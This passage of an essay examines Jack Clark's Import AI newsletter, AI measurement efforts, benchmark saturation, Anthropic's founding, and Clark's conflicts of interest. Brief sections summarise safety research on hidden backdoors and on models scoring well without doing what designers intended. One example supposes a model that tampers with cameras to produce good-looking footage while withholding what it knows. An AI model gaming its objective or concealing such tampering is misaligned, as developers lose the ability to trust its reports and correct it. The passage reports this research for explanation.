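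Britain's medicines regulator and NICE, which advises the country's health service on treatments, were early users of the framework. They were adapting it to help sort new technologies for assessment.

### Counting computing power

Clark was an ordinary member of the other OECD group, which he announced in issue 234. He told readers that it would map the relationship between AI and computing power and what this meant for government policy. The group would look at how much computing power countries had for AI and how much they would need. He saw a division between haves and have-nots at every level, from individual researchers with or without a good graphics card to whole countries, and few governments knew which side they were on.

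The OECD published the group's main report in February 2023. It was mostly a guide to help governments plan their computing capacity, because comparable national figures were still scarce.

### Tests that wear out

Clark's newsletter contained some of the best evidence against relying on measurement. In early 2019, researchers launched SuperGLUE, the set of language tests on which a small Munich system later beat GPT-3, because AI systems had mastered its predecessor, GLUE, surprisingly quickly. SuperGLUE lasted less than two years before Microsoft scored 89.9 on it in the last days of 2020, just above the human baseline of 89.8. Google then reached 90.

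Google's system could score 90 without understanding language as well as people do. At the Stanford workshop, Christopher Potts had said that comparisons between systems and humans often underestimate the humans, and that systems with high scores can fail when someone makes the questions slightly trickier. In issue 230, Clark asked what further progress would mean once a test was saturated. He wanted more and harder tests, grouped into suites.

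In August 2021, Clark and Whittlestone still named SuperGLUE as a benchmark that governments could use to monitor progress in language. They may only have meant it as a familiar example. But if Clark could still recommend a test eight months after reporting its end, a government department would probably find it hard to keep track of which benchmarks were still useful.

One replacement Clark covered was GEM, a set of 11 datasets and tasks for judging AI-generated text. Its makers described each dataset's contents and intended uses, and Clark compared these descriptions to food labels. He expected GEM to provide only "somewhat fuzzy" signals.

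Dynabench addressed the problem of expiry more directly. People test a model on the platform, which then generates new data in the areas where the model does badly, so the test gets harder as models improve. This makes scores from different years hard to compare. Mishra and colleagues had already noted that the same difficulty arose when researchers abandoned easy tests for harder ones. The 2021 AI Index tried out measures that allow a benchmark to change over time, but only for two kinds of formal reasoning, not for the open-ended text that worried Clark.

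A test can also stop being useful because people work to score well on it. Mishra and colleagues warned that researchers who work on a single dataset may improve their scores without improving a system at the real task. Commercial incentives would make this worse. Whittlestone and Clark hoped that governments would publish rankings of the fairest AI products, so that companies would compete to come top. Presumably some companies would make their products fairer, while others would only learn how to score well on the test.

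Clark's response was again to use more measures. In issue 251 he praised Dynaboard, an extension of Dynabench from Facebook and Stanford that scores a model on several qualities at once, including accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Several measures are harder to game than one. But Dynaboard's users decide how much each quality counts, so a company could choose weights that suit its product. A government would have to set the weights itself, which means deciding how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

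### Who does the measuring

The AI industry was involved in most of these projects. Google and OpenAI were among the AI Index's sponsors in 2020, and its 2021 steering committee had members from McKinsey and the AI company AI21 Labs. The OECD's classification group included people from LinkedIn, Deloitte and GitHub as well as governments and universities.

There is little sign that sponsors interfered with the results. The 2021 Index listed "Google's dismissal" of Gebru among the year's biggest AI ethics stories, which followed her account of her departure rather than the company's. A more likely problem is that the things that are easiest to count often make companies look good. Private companies had published more sets of AI principles than any other kind of organisation, so they did well on one of the few ethics measures the Index had.

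Whittlestone and Clark warned that without active governments, industry could end up evaluating its own work, and private funders would pay for measurement designed around commercial interests. They therefore wanted governments to set the objectives and own the tools. The tests would apply to Anthropic's products too, so the argument was not obviously self-serving, but the limit on access to internal information was more convenient for a company like Clark's.

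Whittlestone and Clark had suggested that governments monitor the adoption of AI across the economy. Anthropic has since done some of this monitoring itself. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) examined adoption by different places and businesses. They thanked Clark for his help, along with Deep Ganguli and Michael Sellitto, who had both sat on the AI Index steering committee in 2021. A company can see how people use its products in more detail than any statistics office could, but it also chooses what to publish.

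Stanford still publishes the AI Index every year, but the OECD's work has had more influence on the law. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), OECD definitions helped shape international standards, NIST's guidance on AI risk and, most importantly, the EU's AI Act. This influence isn't all due to Clark's group, because the OECD had set out its basic description of an AI system in 2019, before the group first met. The same study found that the OECD had stretched the meaning of "AI model" in 2022 and again in 2024 without explaining it clearly, which made it harder to distinguish a model from the larger system built around it.

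Governments still lack much of the information Clark wanted them to have. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, notes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It recommends that governments make companies report their systems' capabilities, any incidents and their stocks of AI hardware, and that they protect employees who speak out. These measures would give governments much more information about AI than a customer can get, which was the level of access Whittlestone and Clark had been willing to settle for in 2021.

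## The Anthropic announcement and the newsletter after it

Anthropic introduced itself to the public on 28 May 2021 by announcing that it had raised $124 million. Anthropic (2021) named Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president, and did not mention Clark. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the investment. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested.

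Anthropic planned to spend the money on research that needed a lot of computing power. It wanted to make large AI models more reliable, develop tools for understanding what happens inside them, and build human feedback into how people train and use them. It intended to build its own models, not only study those of other companies. Amodei's stated goal was to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them.

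Most of the press coverage was about the split from OpenAI. The Financial Times report *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) traced it to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion. Reports differed on how many people had left. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counted at least nine besides the Amodeis, while Tech Brew said in *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) that it had heard the number was about twelve. Tech Brew also pointed out that OpenAI was doing its own safety work, including human review and closer monitoring of how customers used GPT-3.

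When Anthropic later raised another $580 million, it dated its founding to "the beginning of 2021". So the "something new" Clark mentioned to readers on 4 January was a company almost from the start.

### The notice in issue 251

Clark told his readers about Anthropic on 31 May, three days after the announcement. The notice was the fourth of seven news items, and he left it out of the issue's title, which listed a Korean GPT-3, facial recognition and fake fingerprints. Clark wrote that since leaving OpenAI he had been thinking about AI policy, measuring AI systems, and how to contribute to AI development in a multi-polar world. He had therefore co-founded Anthropic with some of his "most treasured colleagues and collaborators". He didn't name them or the investors, and he didn't discuss what owning part of an AI company would mean for the newsletter.

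Much of the notice was a job advertisement. Clark wanted technical people to measure and assess Anthropic's own systems and to work on policy by giving governments more information. People who test a company's models have something useful to tell officials, and they also give the company some influence over what officials hear.

Clark's request for comments on the OECD's draft classification came two items earlier. Readers who stopped there would have learned that he co-chaired the project, but not that he had started a company with an interest in the result. At least one journalist seems to have missed the notice. VentureBeat's *China's massive multimodal model highlights AI research gap* repeated Clark's point from issue 251 about the spread of GPT-3-style models, but still called him OpenAI's policy director.

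The notice fits OpenAI's December forecast of more research and less product development. Clark wrote that Anthropic was focused on its research agenda "right now", and Amodei expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term". The forecast held for the rest of 2021 but not in the long run, because Anthropic went on to sell the chatbot Claude.

### Scaling, safety and a new guest writer

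Clark returned to his usual material in the next issue, *Import AI 252*, where he advertised a job at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and described DeepMind software for training AI agents to use Android phones. He didn't mention Anthropic in that issue or in issue 253.

The main story in issue 253 was about scaling, the practice of improving AI models by making them larger and training them on more data. Google had trained an image-recognition system on three billion images, and it set a record of 90.45 per cent on ImageNet. Clark was more interested that the system still scored 84.86 per cent when given only ten labelled examples of each category, which suggested to him that larger networks learn more efficiently. He titled the issue "The scaling will continue until performance saturates" and didn't expect performance to saturate soon. He didn't mention that this was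 encouraging for Anthropic, which had just raised $124 million to work on large models.

Later in the year, Clark wrote about safety more directly in *Import AI 269*, summarising a paper by researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI on unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. The researchers wanted systems that could cope with rare events and deliberate attacks, and better ways to notice when a model behaves oddly or contains a hidden backdoor. They also wanted to teach models what people value, and to stop them from finding ways to score well without doing what their designers intended. Clark thought most of their recommendations came down to testing. He called the paper a continuation of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published about five years earlier, and argued that the problems mattered more now that companies were putting models like GPT-3 on the open internet. He didn't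 mention that Anthropic had listed *Concrete Problems* among its team's past research when it launched.

In issue 266 Clark had covered DeepMind's attempts to make language models less toxic. DeepMind tried filtering the training data, filtering the model's output, and steering the model away from toxic text as it wrote. All three worked to some degree, but they also tended to remove harmless text about marginalised groups. After the strongest measures, human reviewers found that most of the output the automatic detector still flagged was not toxic. Clark praised DeepMind for publishing the problems along with the successes.

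The last issue of the year, *Import AI 278*, contained Clark's most technical safety item (Clark, 2021). It introduced "eliciting latent knowledge", a problem posed by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. Suppose developers train a model to predict what a set of cameras will show, then use it to choose actions that lead to good-looking footage. Tampering with the cameras is one way to get such footage. The model may have information about the tampering that the footage doesn't reveal, so the developers need a way to train it to report that information. Clark didn't expect a quick solution, but he thought even partial progress would help people build more reliable systems.

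These three are the main safety items in issues 252, 253, 260 to 269, 275, 277 and 278. In a similar number of issues between January and May, Clark wrote four such items and van der Merwe wrote six. So safety coverage shrank after Anthropic's launch, mainly because van der Merwe's section had ended.

Clark found another guest writer, Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, whose section ran in issues 266 to 269 as an "experiment". Gupta mostly wrote about harms that AI was already causing, rather than the long-term risks a reader might have expected in a newsletter by the co-founder of a safety company. In one item he described a patient whom doctors had denied opioids because an algorithm rated her a high addiction risk. She had been collecting prescriptions in her own name for two rescue dogs. In another he complained that researchers had found anything practical in only 39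 of 169 publications on AI governance tools.

### Writing about competitors

Clark was usually generous about other companies' research. In August he called DeepMind's work on game-playing agents impressive and compared the agents' simulated world to Hamlet's nutshell. He was more critical of how companies released their models. When the Israeli company AI21 Labs launched a language model slightly larger than GPT-3, Clark noted that it had written little about ethics or safety, and that it let people sign up automatically while OpenAI controlled access. He made these points even though an acquaintance from AI21 sat on the AI Index's steering committee. He also asked again why Google was giving away computing power for open models, after a group used it to build a code-writing system. He suggested that Google might just want more people to use its chips, "but if so, tell us!"

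In *Import AI 270*, Clark (2021) reported that Microsoft and Nvidia had trained a model with 530 billion parameters, and that the competition to build the largest models "continues unabated". He wrote about this competition as an observer, although he had co-founded a company that was also developing large models.

Clark disclosed his ties inconsistently in these months, sometimes within a single issue. In issue 260 he reported that the robotics company Covariant had raised $80 million and disclosed that he used to work with some of its founders: "Very nice people!" In the next item he listed Anthropic among the new AI startups without saying that it was his. In issue 262 he told readers that a paper on OpenAI's image model CLIP was one of the last things he had worked on there, but he didn't remind them of his new company when he criticised AI21.

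Clark's most important omission was in issue 265, where he promoted his and Jess Whittlestone's proposal that governments should monitor AI development. He said he had co-written it and asked readers who worked in government to get in touch, because he wanted to help put it into practice. He didn't mention Anthropic. Officials who opened the paper would find his affiliation, but those who read only the newsletter would not have known that the proposal came partly from a company it would apply to.

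In November he discussed an essay by Meredith Whittaker, an adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission, who argued that large companies had captured AI research because they had the most data and computing power. In *Import AI 275*, Clark (2021) called this critique good "because it's correct", but he couldn't see how Whittaker proposed to build a counterweight. He again didn't mention his own company, which was raising private money to buy computing power.

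*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic's first paper, was published in December. Clark co-wrote it. It examined simple ways to make a text-based assistant helpful, honest and harmless, such as giving it a suitable prompt. In *Import AI 277*, Clark (2021) reported the news under the heading "Anthropic bits and pieces" and reminded readers that "my dayjob is at Anthropic". The year before, he had used a similar heading for an OpenAI result without explaining why.

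Clark showed restraint in giving the paper only one sentence and a link, with no comment on why it mattered. Google's GLaM and DeepMind's Gopher, two large language models in the same issue, each got a full item with results. However, the reminder came after both of those items. Clark seems to have thought he owed readers disclosure when he wrote about Anthropic or his old colleagues. A newspaper editor would probably have asked for it when he wrote about Anthropic's rivals and regulators as well.

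### Can a founder cover his own industry?

The basic objection to Import AI is that its author stands to gain or lose from what happens to the companies he writes about and from how governments regulate them. He may not notice how this affects his judgement. In issue 268, for example, Clark discussed a critique of the AI field's appetite for ever-larger datasets. He found such critiques valuable but felt "a bit grumpy" that many of them assumed there was an easy way to build systems that needed less data. He was probably right, but his view also suits a company that trains large models.

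Clark also knows things he cannot publish. For most of 2021, his readers learned less about Anthropic's work than about Google's or DeepMind's, even though he knew far more about Anthropic's.

Clark's defenders can point out that he openly introduces himself as a co-founder of Anthropic on the newsletter's Substack page, where he also says he wants to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to more people. Because he works from published papers and links to them, readers can check most of his items for misleading summaries. But the links don't show which papers he left out, and readers can't check his opinions about what a result means in the same way.

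His long record is probably the best defence, and it has persuaded at least one sceptic. In *12 posts tagged "jack-clark"*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison discussed a March 2025 interview in which Clark predicted AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. Willison wrote that he tends to ignore such predictions, especially from AI labs that are raising money and trying to influence US policy, but he took Clark more seriously than most because of his "excellent long-running newsletter". Willison's reaction also shows why the conflict matters, because the trust Clark earns by summarising papers makes people more receptive to what he says on Anthropic's behalf.

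The argument became a public row in October 2025, when Clark published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". In it he described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, responded on X by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses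 Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Sacks could cite Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires large AI companies to report on safety. Anthropic was the only major AI lab to endorse it. But a law aimed at large companies seems unlikely to crush small ones unless legislators later extend it to them. A reporter who heard Clark give the essay as a speech at a safety conference in Berkeley wrote in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that it felt genuine, and that a truly sophisticated strategy would probably not involve making an enemy of the federal government. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed to Sacks's own conflict of interest, since he had made much of his fortune investing in technology companies.

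Clark's earlier writing doesn't look much like a campaign of fear. In December 2021 he compared large language models to "extremely dumb brains in jars". In a 2024 essay that Willison quoted, he admitted that people who forecast AI risks are bad at predicting their timing and severity, and called it a big problem when those people use their forecasts to justify policy. He also warned that governments rarely give back the powers they acquire.

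Clark could sincerely fear AI and still have a conflict of interest, because he could also favour rules that his company would find easier to follow than its competitors would. Sacks was wrong to treat the essay as proof of a scheme, but readers have good reason to be careful with Clark's views on regulation. They have less reason to distrust his account of a paper they can read themselves.

The quarrel continued in August 2026, when Sacks, who had left his White House job, repeated the charge on a podcast, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Clark was also still writing Import AI. Issue 449 is dated 16 March 2026 in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and he had reached issue 482 by the autumn. He opened *Import AI 482* with a Chinese test of how well AI can write software for Huawei's chips, and told readers that the newsletter runs on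 "arXiv, cappuccinos, and feedback from readers".
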